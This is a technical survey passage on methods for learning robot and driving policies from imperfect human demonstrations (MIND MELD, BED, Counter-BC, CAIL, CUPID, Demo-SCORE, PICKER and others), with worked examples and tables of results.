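1. A group of people watch recorded drives in a simulator and turn a steering wheel to show how the car should have steered. These are the *calibration tasks*.
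2. A path planner that has a map of the obstacles finds a good route from every point of each drive, and a controller converts the route into the right steering angle, o. If the person's angle is a, her error is corrected by adding d = o − a.
3. A neural network learns to predict d from the person's labels shortly before and after each moment, together with a short list of numbers, w, that describes her labelling habits. The network and everyone's w train together.
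4. A new person labels the same drives. The network stays fixed, and only her w changes, starting from the average of the first group.
5. When she teaches the car a new task, the network adds its predicted d to each of her labels. The corrected labels then go into DAgger.

To stop the network from ignoring w, another network has to recover w from the labels and the predicted correction. This pushes w to contain information about how the person labels.

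An invented example shows why labels from later moments matter. The correct steering angles over five moments are 0, 10, 20, 10 and 0 degrees. A driver who turns half as far as she should, one moment too late, gives the labels 0, 0, 5, 10 and 5, then 0 at the sixth moment. Doubling each label and moving it one moment earlier recovers the correct sequence. The network can learn such a rule, but it needs the next label to correct the current one.

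A correction like this helps explain why the driver's raw label differs from the policy's action. If her corrected label matches the action, the difference probably came from the way she labels. If the corrected label still differs, DAgger treats the policy as wrong.

Calibration can also reveal an error that everyone makes. If all drivers respond half a second late, their labels agree closely and ILEED would rate them all as skilled, but comparing their labels with the planner's angles reveals the delay. Calibration covers only a narrow range of errors, though, because the network receives steering labels and w but not the camera image or the car's position. It can learn that a driver turns too far or too late, but not that she brakes at utility boxes or overlooks obstacles on the left.

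### The driving study

Schrum and colleagues trained the network on labels from 76 people and tested it on 42 others. Each person labelled 16 recorded drives, the first four for practice. On the calibration tasks, the corrections improved the labels by 55% for the training group and 37.6% for the test group. The test group's gain is more relevant because the network had not trained on that group's labels.

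Each of the 42 people then taught a simulated car to reach a large orange ball without hitting obstacles. They did this once each with behaviour cloning, DAgger and MIND MELD, in random order. The car had a camera but no map of the obstacles or the ball.

| | Behaviour cloning | DAgger | MIND MELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average final distance from the ball | 28.2 | 24.8 | 20.4 |
| How often MIND MELD reached the ball in comparison | 2.6 times as often | 2.1 times as often | – |

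By the seventh round of teaching, every car taught with MIND MELD had reached the ball at least once. Neither of the other methods achieved this during the study. Participants also rated MIND MELD as more intelligent, more trustworthy and less work to teach, although they gave the same kind of corrections to DAgger.

DAgger brought the car closer to the ball than behaviour cloning did (p = 0.01), whereas robot-centred labels had led to worse policies in the robot-arm study. The two studies used very different tasks and labelling methods, so neither result shows which kind of sampling is better in general.

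Two findings suggest that MIND MELD corrected for people's habits. The descriptions w correlated moderately with how far people turned the wheel too much or too little (r = −0.47) and with how early or late they responded (r = 0.49). The advantage over DAgger was also larger for people who responded later (r = 0.36). However, only MIND MELD had calibration data with known answers. The comparison also lacked a version that applied the same correction to everyone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning about each person.

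### When the calibration tasks differ from the real one

MIND MELD assumes that people make the same kinds of error in every task. The driving study was only a weak test of this assumption, because the new task resembled the calibration tasks. In the 2021 work, the corrections improved labels by 61% on calibration tasks and by 55% on new ones, but the labellers there were programs with a fixed style.

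Real people may change their style with the situation. Suppose a driver turns only half as far as she should during slow calibration drives, so the network learns to double her labels. On a fast road, she turns 12 degrees where 10 would be right. The correction doubles this to 24 degrees, increasing the error from 2 degrees to 14. The network has no access to the car's speed, so it can't learn when to stop doubling. Schrum and colleagues also expect people's styles to change over longer periods of teaching, which would make an old calibration misleading.

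The method also has trouble when a task has more than one good solution. Schrum and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that it assumes one best solution, although one person may prefer a scenic route and another the fastest. If the planner passes an obstacle on the right and a driver safely passes it on the left, the calibration data record a large error, and the network may learn to "correct" labels that were fine.

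Calibration also requires a task that a computer can already solve. That was easy in the simulator, where the planner had a complete map, but folding laundry has no comparable source of exact answers. If calibration is limited to tasks simple enough to compute, it may miss the errors that people make in harder ones. The team planned to try a robot arm next and expected people to show different habits there, because an arm moves in more ways than a steering wheel.

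For unfamiliar tasks, a robot can help the person teach better instead of rewriting her labels. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) describes a robot that estimates how someone's teaching falls short and gives her advice. An additional network makes this estimate while she teaches, without needing the right answers for the new task. In driving-simulator studies, the advice improved people's demonstrations in two respects (p < 0.001) and led to better learning on new tasks, though the evidence for the second effect was much weaker (p = 0.045). Unlike a fixed correction, advice that she turns too late lets the person judge when to apply it.

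## Detecting and rewriting demonstrations that do not fit the rest

ILEED needs a record of who gave each demonstration, and MIND MELD needs tasks with known answers. Often a designer has only a pool of recordings of mixed quality. Some methods for this case treat disagreement with the rest of the pool as a sign of error, and either discard the demonstrations that differ or rewrite their actions. This works well when the unusual recordings are mistakes, but it can do harm when one of them is the only recording of a rare situation.

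### How BED decides what to discard

In *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, Sojib and Begum (2024) propose Behavior Cloning for Error Detection (BED). They assume that most demonstrations in the pool are correct, and that correct ones resemble one another while bad ones vary. BED therefore treats the largest group of similar demonstrations as correct.

It trains a cloning policy on the pool together with a weight wᵢ for each demonstration. This policy serves only to find misfits, and the designer later trains a separate policy on whatever BED keeps. In simplified form, training minimises

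L = Σ wᵢdᵢ + k(mN − Σ wᵢ)².

N is the number of demonstrations, m is the share the designer expects to be correct, and k sets the penalty for missing that share. The misfit dᵢ combines the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the recorded ones with the distance between this demonstration's path and the weighted average path of the pool. BED stretches or compresses all the paths to the same length before measuring that distance.

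The derivative of L with respect to wᵢ is dᵢ − 2k(mN − Σ wᵢ). The second term is the same for every demonstration, so it acts as a common cutoff. A demonstration's weight rises if its misfit dᵢ is below the cutoff and falls if it is above, but stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are five demonstrations, a quota of four and k = 1. All the weights start at 0.5, so the cutoff is 2 × (4 − 2.5) = 3. If the misfits are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 3.5, the first four weights rise and the fifth falls. The fifth demonstration then has less influence on the policy's training, so its misfit increases further. At the end, BED rounds each weight to 0 or 1 and discards the demonstrations with weight 0.

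BED has to discard some demonstrations to meet its quota, even if none are bad. If the fifth misfit were only 0.5, the cutoff would shrink as the weights rose, and the fifth weight would still end at 0. Sojib and Begum acknowledge that BED discards good demonstrations when the designer overestimates the number of bad ones.

### Errors by people new to robots

To study natural mistakes, Sojib and Begum collected Layman V1.0, a dataset of 1,200 demonstrations. Fifteen people with no experience of robotics used a phone app to control robot arms. In simulation, they lifted a block, moved a can and placed a square nut on a peg. With a real arm, they closed a drawer and moved a spoon from a holder to a cup. Some people made irrelevant movements but finished the task, while others failed. The dataset also includes deliberate errors, many by the first author, such as throwing the spoon onto the table.

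The main test replaced 20% of a set of expert demonstrations with bad ones. These are the results for failed attempts, using cloning with memory as the final policy:

| Task | Success, expert data only | Success, 20% failed attempts | Success after BED | Failed attempts that BED missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 99% | 71% | 90% | 1 of 20 |
| Can | 69% | 59% | 67% | 4 of 30 |
| Square | 57% | 23% | 52% | 7 of 20 |
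| Drawer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 2 of 14 |
| Spoon | 100% | 20% | 100% | 1 of 20 |

BED recovered most or all of the lost performance, but it had the correct quota because the researchers knew that 80% of the demonstrations were good.

They also varied the quota on the Can task, and one result is hard to interpret. With 60 bad demonstrations out of 150 and a quota of 30 discards, they report no misses. Discarding only 30 would have left at least 30 bad demonstrations in the pool, so either BED exceeded its quota or the count of misses means something else. The table shows that without a quota, BED missed between 0 and 5 bad demonstrations and discarded 2 or 3 good ones, but the accompanying text says it mislabelled no good data.

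A more serious concern is that the first author supplied all the good demonstrations in four of the five tasks, while the natural errors came from lay users. BED may therefore have been separating one person's style from everyone else's. Its results on deliberate errors are consistent with this. Across the five tasks, it missed 27 of 104 deliberate errors, compared with 8 of 104 meandering attempts and 15 of 104 failed ones. Sojib and Begum attribute the difference to the efficient movements an expert makes even when pursuing the wrong goal. Both explanations are plausible, and testing BED on a pool where lay users also supplied the good demonstrations would help decide between them.

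### Discarding parts of a demonstration

BED throws away a whole recording because of one bad stretch. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) uses BED as a first stage and then divides each recording into subtasks, such as picking up a coffee pod and inserting it into a machine. GiB learns the normal range of each subtask from the recordings BED kept. It then scores every subtask by its average distance from that range and discards the most distant ones.

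In four simulated tasks, GiB's average success rate was 73%, compared with 71% for BED and 65% without filtering. The gap was larger on a real arm that had to put a piece of broccoli in a drawer and close it:

| Training data | Success on the full task |
|---|---|
| All 60 demonstrations | 15% |
| Only the 40 good ones | 15% |
| Selected by BED | 45% |
| Selected by GiB | 70% |

Removing exactly the bad demonstrations did not help. BED's success rate was three times as high as with this perfect selection, so BED must have selected different demonstrations. With only 20 to 40 trials per method, chance may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a better policy as proof that the people whose demonstrations were discarded were wrong.

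Finer filtering doesn't always help either. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) compares three strategies on three tasks and reports that choosing demonstrations by separate criteria for each phase of a task was never the best strategy and was the worst on two of the tasks.

### Why consistent data are easier to learn from

*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) explains how a consistent pool of demonstrations can help a learner even if it is no more correct. The paper defines good data as data that keep the learned policy in the states the demonstrator visited. *Action divergence* is how much the policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's in a given state. *Transition diversity* is how much the next state varies after the same action in the same state, for example because a tyre slips.

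Their main theorem limits the drift away from the demonstrator's states:

D(ρ_policy, ρ_demonstrator) ≤ (1/H) Σ (H − t) · Dₜ.

Here ρ is the distribution of visited states and H is the number of steps. Dₜ is the average action divergence at step t, over the states that the policy itself reaches. Both sides use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The factor H − t gives early steps more weight. In a 100-step task, a given divergence over the first ten steps adds about 17 times as much to the limit as the same divergence over the last ten.

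An erratic demonstrator increases action divergence because a few examples give the learner a poor estimate of her usual action. If her steering varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the average of four examples is typically off by 2.5 degrees, and the average of 100 by 0.5.

Variation in what happens *after* an action can improve the policy. If a gust of wind pushes the car sideways and the driver steers back, the recording shows a correct response to a new state. Belkhale and colleagues tested this with programmed demonstrators in two simulated tasks. They added noise either to the demonstrator's actions or to the movements that followed, in amounts that produced the same spread of states. With few demonstrations, noise in the actions did much more damage. Noise in the movements often improved the policy, until there was too little data to cover the states.

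This account offers another explanation for BED's results. Discarding an unusual demonstration makes the remaining actions more predictable, whether or not the demonstration was wrong. Consistency is also a poor guide to skill. In robomimic's Square task, action variance was nearly the same for the better operators (0.062) and the worse ones (0.061), but policies trained on their data succeeded 36% and 2% of the time, respectively. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that their measure, taken one moment at a time, missed the different ways in which the worse operators grasped the nut. They also warn that selecting for consistency could leave only demonstrators from a small range of institutions.

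### Rewriting an action to what the person may have meant

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, keep every demonstration but let the learner change the recorded actions. They assume that a teacher has a simple policy in mind and that errors make it look more complicated than it is. For each recorded action a in state s, their method, Counter-BC, considers all the actions within a radius Δ:

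C(s, a) = {a′ : ‖a − a′‖ ≤ Δ}.

These *counterfactual* actions are the ones that the person might have meant. The quantity to minimise, summed over all the recorded states and actions, is

L = − Σ π̂(a′|s) · log π(a′|s), over all a′ in C(s, a).

The policy π gives a probability to every possible action, and π̂ is π restricted to the set C and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. L is small when π is confident about a single action in C, whether or not that action is the recorded one.

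Suppose a robot playing air hockey can move its paddle sideways at a speed of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. A person demonstrates 0.3, and Δ is 0.4, so the set contains 0, 0.3 and 0.6. A "confident" policy here gives 97% to one speed and 1% to each of the others:

| Policy | Loss in behaviour cloning | Loss in Counter-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Confident in 0.6 | 4.61 | 0.12 |
| 25% for each speed | 1.39 | 1.39 |
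| Confident in 0.9 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

Another person then demonstrates a speed of 0.9 in the same state. The set for that action contains 0.6 and 0.9, so 0.6 is the only speed in both sets. A policy that concentrates its probability on 0.6 has a total loss of 0.20, while one that divides its probability between the two demonstrated speeds has a loss of about 1.66. Counter-BC therefore favours 0.6, although nobody demonstrated it. This is a good correction if one person moved too slowly and the other too fast.

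If both demonstrated actions were right, an action between them may still be bad. Sagheb and Losey acknowledge that their method suits tasks with one good solution. They expect a robot that saw people pass an obstacle on both sides to settle on one side. But by the arithmetic above, if the radius is large enough for the two sets to overlap, an action between the two demonstrated ones has the lowest loss.

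### The radius, and what the theory proves

A one-dimensional test in the paper shows why the radius matters. The ideal action is |s| − 0.5, a V-shaped function, and the simulated teacher adds a random error of up to 0.5 in either direction. At s = 0.6, the ideal action is 0.1 and the demonstrations range from −0.4 to 0.6.

- With Δ = 0, Counter-BC is ordinary behaviour cloning and tries to match the noise.
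- With Δ = 0.5, the lowest demonstration allows actions up to 0.1 and the highest allows actions from 0.1 upwards. Given enough data, only the ideal action fits them all.
- With Δ = 2, every action between −1 and 1 fits every demonstration. A straight line then does as well as the V, and the learned policy loses the shape.

The middle case works because the radius matches the largest error and the errors fall equally on both sides. If every teacher also aimed 0.3 too high, the demonstrations would range from −0.1 to 0.9, and the only action that fits them all would be 0.4. Counter-BC would remove the random error but keep the systematic error.

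In the first version of their paper, Sagheb and Losey claim to prove that the method can "extract the desired policy from imperfect data". In the revised abstract, they claim only "a simple and similar-to-demonstration policy", which is closer to what the mathematics supports. They prove that L is the sum of two terms, one that rewards confidence within the set and one that penalises probability outside it. Neither term makes the policy choose similar actions in neighbouring states. They rely for that on the tendency of neural networks to change their output gradually, which makes a simple policy likely but does not guarantee that it is the one the teacher intended.

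### Twenty people teach air hockey

Sagheb and Losey tested Counter-BC on four simulated tasks, with programmed teachers and with real people. Twenty people taught three of the tasks, and the fourth used robomimic's recordings of moving a can. These are the relative improvements over other methods:

| Compared with | Crossing an intersection | Balancing a pole | Car racing | Moving a can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
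| Plain cloning | 10% | 39% | 2,370% | 21% |
| Cloning with estimated expertise | 144% | 129% | 1,179% | 13% |
| Cloning with memory | 8% | 51% | 276% | 15% |
| BCND | 9% | 38% | 563% | 11% |

BCND is an earlier method that concentrates on the most common action in each state. The racing improvements are so large partly because the other policies barely drove. An improvement of 2,370% means covering about 25 times the distance. The method that estimates expertise is a simplified ILEED that has no record of who gave which demonstration, so its poor results are weak evidence about the original.

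Counter-BC had no clear advantage when the teacher made no errors. BCND sometimes did better when a programmed teacher usually chose the best action but occasionally made a random error, the kind of noise BCND handles best. Too large a radius could make Counter-BC worse than plain cloning. For actions scaled to a length of at most 1, Sagheb and Losey recommend a radius of 0.2 for skilled teachers and up to 0.5 for novices. They used 0.4 except when testing the radius itself.

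The same 20 people then used a joystick to teach a real robot arm air hockey. Each recorded two minutes of play, and they sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-centre. The researchers trained policies on between 200 and 3,200 moments drawn at random from everyone's play, and tested each method 50 times. Counter-BC hit the puck more often than plain cloning, BCND and the simplified ILEED (p < 0.001 for each), and took less time per hit. It didn't move the paddle significantly less per hit than the simplified ILEED, whose paddle mostly stayed near its starting position and missed.

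This is good evidence that rewriting actions helps with the scattered errors novices make with a joystick. All 20 people were trying to do the same thing in similar situations, which is the setting Sagheb and Losey designed the method for.

### One driver yields to an ambulance

Suppose a pool contains 100 drives of 200 steps each. In only one drive, an ambulance approaches, and the driver correctly pulls over for 40 steps. The figures in this example are invented, but the procedure follows the two methods.

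BED would proceed as follows:

1. Every drive starts with a weight of 0.5. The 99 ordinary drives dominate the training of the policy, which learns to keep going.
2. The policy's squared error is about 0.01 in ordinary steps and 0.8 while she pulls over. Her drive averages 0.168, nearly 17 times as much as the others. Her path also leaves the average path.
3. Her weight falls, so the policy has even less reason to fit her actions.
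4. With a quota of 80%, BED discards 20 drives. Hers is among them unless at least 20 others fit even worse.
5. The final policy trains on a pool without ambulances.

A flexible network that receives the ambulance as an input might learn her 40 steps before her weight falls, and then only her unusual path would count against her. GiB could be worse in one respect, because if its script treated pulling over as a separate subtask, it would keep her ordinary driving and remove only the part that nobody else demonstrated.

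Counter-BC would keep her drive but might change the actions recorded in it. If each action is written as two numbers, steering towards the roadside and speed, ordinary driving is (0, 0.9) and her action when pulling over is (0.3, 0.1).

1. With Δ = 0.4, the set contains every action within 0.4 of (0.3, 0.1).
2. Driving on is 0.85 away, so a policy that confidently drives past the ambulance has a high loss in these states.
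3. Slowing down without leaving the lane, at (0, 0.3), is only 0.36 away. The loss is as low for this as for pulling over.
4. The network's preference for gradual changes favours whatever is closer to ordinary driving. The car may therefore slow down and stay in the ambulance's way.

If she had only eased off to (0, 0.6), the set would include driving on at 0.9, and her milder response could be lost entirely. If no sensor registers the ambulance, the ordinary drives outweigh hers, as with the unrecorded siren.

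None of the experiments with BED, GiB or Counter-BC contains a correct demonstration of a situation that no other demonstrator met. The closest is a test by Sojib and colleagues in which a robot picks up a pot. The robot takes the left handle in 20 demonstrations and the right in 20, and 20 more are wrong. BED found all the wrong ones and kept demonstrations of both handles. This shows that BED can accept two solutions, but each had 20 demonstrations to support it.

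One recording in the same paper is closer to the ambulance example. While making coffee, the robot nudges a pod upright, which rarely happens in the data, and GiB's measure of deviation peaks. The measure then falls over the next 200 steps, which Sojib and colleagues interpret as a recovery. They propose to detect and keep such recoveries in future. This extension might keep the demonstration of a driver who pulls over for an ambulance and then rejoins the road, because her deviation would rise and fall in a similar way. But it might also keep a demonstration in which the driver stops for no reason and then continues.

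Sojib and Begum could reply that learning from an unlabelled pool is hardly possible without assuming that the majority is right. The later paper adds that BED defines an inconsistent action by comparison with *similar* states. If the ambulance is visible, the driver's state isn't similar to anyone else's, so her action doesn't contradict theirs. This is a fair defence of comparing actions, but the comparison of paths has no such exception, and the quota still requires BED to discard someone's demonstration.

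Sagheb and Losey advise designers to reduce the radius, or measure distance in another way, where nearby numbers stand for different behaviours, such as pulling over and slowing down in the lane. With a radius of 0.2, the set would no longer contain (0, 0.3), and any action in it would steer at least partly towards the roadside. But the method uses one radius for the whole pool, so a smaller radius would also leave more of the novices' errors uncorrected. To reduce it only at the moments that needed it, a designer would already have to know which unusual actions to trust.

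Both methods look only at the recordings. *SCIZOR* (2025), which filters single moments instead of whole demonstrations, notes that poor data can obscure rare but informative actions, so keeping everything is also risky. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) instead select demonstrations by their effect on the policy's performance, after finding that general measures of quality sometimes did worse than choosing at random. This method would favor the driver's recording only if the test drives included an ambulance.

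## Using ratings and task outcomes to judge demonstrations and policies

BED and Counter-BC compare recordings only with one another, so they can't establish that the one driver who pulled over for an ambulance was right. That takes evidence from outside the recordings, such as a person's rating of her action or the results of test drives. Methods from around 2020 mostly used ratings. Since 2025, several have used the policy's own successes and failures.

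### Spreading a few ratings over many demonstrations

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, argue that rating an action is often easier than performing it, since a basketball fan can recognise good play without being a good player. Their method, 2IWIL, needs ratings for only part of the data. A rating r is the probability that a recorded state and action came from the best policy and not from a worse one. If x stands for a state and action together, and α is the share of the recordings that came from the best policy, Bayes' rule gives

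p_best(x) = (r(x) / α) · p(x).

Here p(x) is how often x occurs in the recordings, and p_best(x) is how often it would occur if the best policy had supplied them all. Giving each example a weight of r/α therefore makes a mixed set of recordings resemble the best policy's behaviour. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate α as the average of the available ratings.
2. Train a classifier on the rated and unrated examples, and use it to predict the missing ratings.
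3. Train the policy on all the examples with weights of r/α.

The last step uses adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations while the policy learns to make this harder. The discriminator maximises

E_policy[log D(x)] + E_demos[(r(x) / α) · log(1 − D(x))],

where E is an average and D(x) is the estimated probability that x came from the policy.

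Suppose the average rating is 0.4. Braking at a grey utility box is rated 0.1, so its weight is 0.25, while driving past at normal speed is rated 0.8 and has a weight of 2. Even if three out of four recordings show braking, driving past has 73% of the total weight, so ratings can outweigh a habit that most demonstrators share.

Wu and colleagues tested 2IWIL on simulated movement tasks. One fully trained policy and two partly trained ones supplied equal amounts of data, and 20% of the examples had ratings. In most tasks, 2IWIL did much better than the same kind of learning without ratings, and it tolerated random noise in the ratings. However, a classifier supplied the ratings instead of people, so the tests don't show what happens when a rater shares the driver's belief about utility boxes and rates every stop at 0.9.

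Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, train a model to predict ratings in a related environment, such as a simulation, and transfer its predictions to the real robot, so that no one has to rate demonstrations of the target task. This works only if the states and actions in the two environments correspond.

### Learning the weights from an evaluation

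Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, object that ratings are hard to obtain and can be biased, for example if a cautious rater gives lower scores. Their method, CAIL, learns a weight β, or *confidence*, for each recorded state-action pair and raises it if giving that pair more weight would improve the results of a separate evaluation.

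The *inner loss*, L_in, measures how poorly the policy imitates the weighted demonstrations. The *outer loss*, L_out, measures how poorly the learned model does in the evaluation. If θ stands for the model's parameters, and μ and η are step sizes, each round has three steps:

1. Take a trial step: θ′ = θ − μ ∇_θ L_in(θ, β).
2. Update the confidences: β_new = β − η ∇_β L_out(θ′).
3. Return to the original θ and take the real step: θ_new = θ − μ ∇_θ L_in(θ, β_new).

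In a much simplified example, θ is a single number, the speed at which a car passes a utility box. One demonstrator drives past at a speed of 1, and another stops (0). Both confidences start at 0.5, and so does the policy's speed. The inner loss is ½ Σ βᵢ(θ − aᵢ)², where aᵢ is the demonstrated speed. The evaluation favours full speed, so the outer loss is ½(θ′ − 1)². With μ = 0.4 and η = 2, the first round goes as follows:

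1. The two demonstrations pull equally in opposite directions, so the trial speed stays at 0.5.
2. More weight on the first demonstration would have raised the trial speed and lowered the outer loss. Its confidence rises to 0.7, and the other falls to 0.3.
3. The real step increases the speed to 0.58.

Further rounds move the speed closer to 1. In CAIL itself, the evaluation uses a few demonstrations that someone has ranked from best to worst. Zhang and colleagues report that CAIL outperformed earlier methods in simulation and on real robots, and that it learned a successful policy even without optimal demonstrations. They prove that the outer loss falls in every round if steps that improve imitation of the weighted data also improve the evaluation.

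These judgments therefore depend on which situations the evaluation covers. If none of the ranked demonstrations includes an ambulance, CAIL has little basis for assigning more confidence to the driver who pulled over.

### Learning from the policy's own attempts

A ranking still requires human judgement of the demonstrations. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, instead had the policy attempt the task and recorded only whether each attempt succeeded. Their demonstrations were also all successful, but they wanted to find the ones that a policy can't reproduce reliably, such as those that pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. This grasp works for a human operator but may fail when a policy tries it.

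Their method, Demo-SCORE, has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, and have it attempt the task at several stages of training.
2. For every stage except the last, train a small classifier on the attempts. From the robot's own state at one moment, such as its joint positions, it predicts whether the attempt succeeded.
3. Keep the classifier that best predicts the attempts from the last stage. This guards against a classifier that fits only one version of the policy.
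4. Average the classifier's predictions over each demonstration, and keep the demonstration only if this average exceeds the average over the attempts in the classifier's training data. Train a new policy on what remains.

If the attempts average 0.60, a demonstration with an average of 0.82 stays and one with 0.35 goes. In the simulated Square task, Chen and colleagues mixed one skilled person's demonstrations with those of scripted programs that grasped the nut differently. These are the average success rates over six mixtures:

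| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 79.9% |
| All demonstrations and the policy's successful attempts | 88.2% |
| Selected by Demo-SCORE without step 3 | 88.5% |
| Selected by Demo-SCORE | 94.4% |

With only 10 attempts from each of the earlier stages, Demo-SCORE still reached 92.0%. On a real two-armed robot, it raised success by 15 to 40 percentage points in four tasks. In a fifth task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the first policy never succeeded, so the classifier had no successes to learn from. Chen and colleagues scored completed subtasks instead, and success on the full task rose from 0 to 20%.

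### Tracing an outcome back to a demonstration

Demo-SCORE discards demonstrations that resemble failed attempts, but a resemblance doesn't establish what caused the failure. CUPID, the method of Agia and colleagues, estimates how the policy's results would change if training gave a particular demonstration slightly more weight. It uses an *influence function*, which approximates this change without retraining. For a demonstrated action a in state s, and an action a′ that the policy took in state s′ during a test run, the influence is

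I = −∇log π(a′|s′)ᵀ · M⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(s, a).

The last term, the gradient of the training loss, determines how extra weight on the demonstrated action would change the policy's parameters. M measures the curvature of the loss over all the training data, so M⁻¹ adjusts the size and direction of that change. The first term converts it into a change in the probability of a′. A positive I means more weight on the demonstration would have made the policy more likely to act as it did.

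To score a demonstration, CUPID adds up the influence of all the demonstration's actions on all the actions in a test run and divides by the length of the run. It multiplies the result by 1 if the run succeeded and by −1 if it failed, then averages over all test runs.

Suppose there are four test runs, one success and three failures, with these invented influences:

| | Influence on the success | Influence on each failure | Score |
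|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration A | 2.0 | 0.5 | (2.0 − 1.5) / 4 = 0.125 |
| Demonstration B | 0.5 | 1.0 | (0.5 − 3.0) / 4 = −0.625 |

CUPID would remove B first. It can also choose which new demonstrations to add from a batch. Agia and colleagues used 100 test runs per task in simulation and 25 on a real arm.

In one of the real-robot tasks, outcomes identified the better strategy even though it was less common and less consistent in the demonstrations. The arm had to move a recycling bin under a receptacle. It slid the bin in two thirds of the demonstrations and picked it up first in the rest. For the tests, the team changed the bin's weight distribution, which the robot couldn't perceive and which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. After selection with CUPID, the success rate was between 84% and 88%. DemInf, an earlier method that favours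 diverse but predictable demonstrations, rated the pick-up demonstrations lower because they varied more, and its policy kept sliding the bin. A majority vote would also have favoured sliding.

CUPID doesn't need any successful runs for this. Presumably, the pick-up demonstrations get a higher score because giving them more weight would have made the failed slides less likely.

In another task, the arm had to pull out a book horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Horizontal pulls were more common in front of a white background, and the policy had partly learned to rely on the background. CUPID identified the horizontal pulls in front of white as harmful, and rebalancing the data raised success from 44% to 84%. The demonstrators had made no mistakes, but the policy had learned the wrong feature. Rebalancing made that feature less useful for predicting the demonstrators' actions.

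### When a correct demonstration gets a low score

A low score means a demonstration makes this policy worse, which can happen even if the demonstrator was right. For example, if a driver correctly slows down for sirens that no sensor records, the policy may do better in test drives without her recordings. Filtering by an accurate influence estimate would then remove them.

The results on robomimic, the data set from operators of mixed skill, also show that a demonstration's value to a policy differs from its quality. DemInf selected the demonstrations with the best human quality labels, but policies trained on CUPID's selections did at least as well as those trained on DemInf's, and often better. Whether a demonstration hurts a policy also depends on what else the policy trains on. In the Square task, removing almost any demonstration, even one by a less skilled operator, lowered success,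 but Chen and colleagues found large gains from filtering in the same task when scripted strategies were mixed in.

Data that CUPID selected for small policies also improved π₀, a much larger pretrained policy, in the two tasks Agia and colleagues tested. This suggests that part of the problem was in the demonstrations, such as clumsy attempts to tie a knot, although the small and large policies could also share a weakness.

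A success label is a crude measure as well. According to *FailPatch* (2026), between 4 and 7 of every 50 successful runs in four simulated tasks contained a serious deviation, such as a collision or picking up the wrong object first. CUPID would credit the demonstrations behind these errors along with those behind the rest of the run. With enough runs, errors that also cause failures should count against those demonstrations, but a collision that never prevents success would go unnoticed.

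### Mixed results in a wider comparison

CUPID's calculations take about as much computing as training the policy, and it also needs test runs. Other methods use influence without test runs. QoQ, the method in *Quality over Quantity* (2026), favours demonstrations whose effect on training resembles that of a few trusted ones. In the paper's own tests on real robots, QoQ led to 86.7% success, compared with 56.7% for the best alternative.

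It did less well in a comparison by Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*. They gave each method a few demonstrations of the target tasks and a large pool from other tasks to choose from. Their comparison also includes DataMIL, which learns to predict performance from the choice of training data, and RoboDrop, which compares gradients during a short initial round of training. The table gives success rates for one of the two policies they tested:

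| Data added to the target demonstrations | LIBERO-100 | LIBERO-X | Minutes per task, LIBERO-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 16.9% | 15 |
| Random selection | 30.9% | 12.6% | 15 |
| QoQ | 29.8% | 11.9% | 28 |
| DataMIL | 30.8% | 11.9% | 520 |
| RoboDrop | 33.4% | 11.4% | 36 |
| PICKER | 35.3% | 18.0% | 17 |

The times include training and testing the final policy. On LIBERO-X, adding no data was better than adding data chosen by any method except PICKER, Jeong and colleagues' own method. Their comparison leaves out CUPID and Demo-SCORE, so it isn't evidence against selection by test runs. But it suggests that a large gain in a method's own tests may not carry over to other data.

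PICKER needs neither test runs nor extra training. It runs the existing policy on each recorded state and measures the error, meaning the difference between the recorded action and the policy's action. A candidate from the pool scores highly if the policy represents its state much like a target state and its error points in the same direction:

score = similarity of the states × agreement of the errors.

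With a similarity of 0.9 and an agreement of 0.8, the score is 0.72. If the error points the opposite way, the score is −0.72, even though the scenes are just as similar.

Like DAgger, PICKER treats every mismatch with a target demonstration as the policy's error. If the target driver brakes at utility boxes, PICKER would therefore search the pool for other drivers who also brake at them.

### Asking for demonstrations where the policy fails

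If no demonstration covers a situation, selecting among existing ones won't help. DISEIL, by Khanal, A V and Rana (2026), in *DISEIL*, treats the policy's failures as gaps in what it has learned and requests new demonstrations to fill them. Each round works as follows:

1. **Find where each failure began.** The policy attempts the task from new starting positions. For each failed run, DISEIL marks the first moment at which the policy's own loss, a measure of how unsure it is, stays above a threshold for several steps.
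2. **Describe that moment in six numbers.** For a pushing task, these are the object's position (two numbers), its orientation (two), how far the run had progressed, and the distance between gripper and object.
3. **Group similar failures.** If there are at least four, a clustering algorithm sorts them into two to six groups.
4. **Choose a group.** Only groups within one member of the largest are eligible. Among these, DISEIL picks the one with the highest average peak loss, after a reduction for groups that resemble ones it has already dealt with.
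5. **Request a demonstration.** A language model proposes a starting position based on the chosen failures. A checker rejects proposals that the robot can't reach or that the policy can already solve.
6. **Retrain.** The expert demonstrates from that position, and a new policy trains on all the data.

If 12 failures form groups of six, five and one, only the first two groups are eligible. The group of five is chosen if its average peak loss is higher. The single failure is ineligible even if its loss is the highest, because Khanal and colleagues don't want to use a demonstration on one unusual run.

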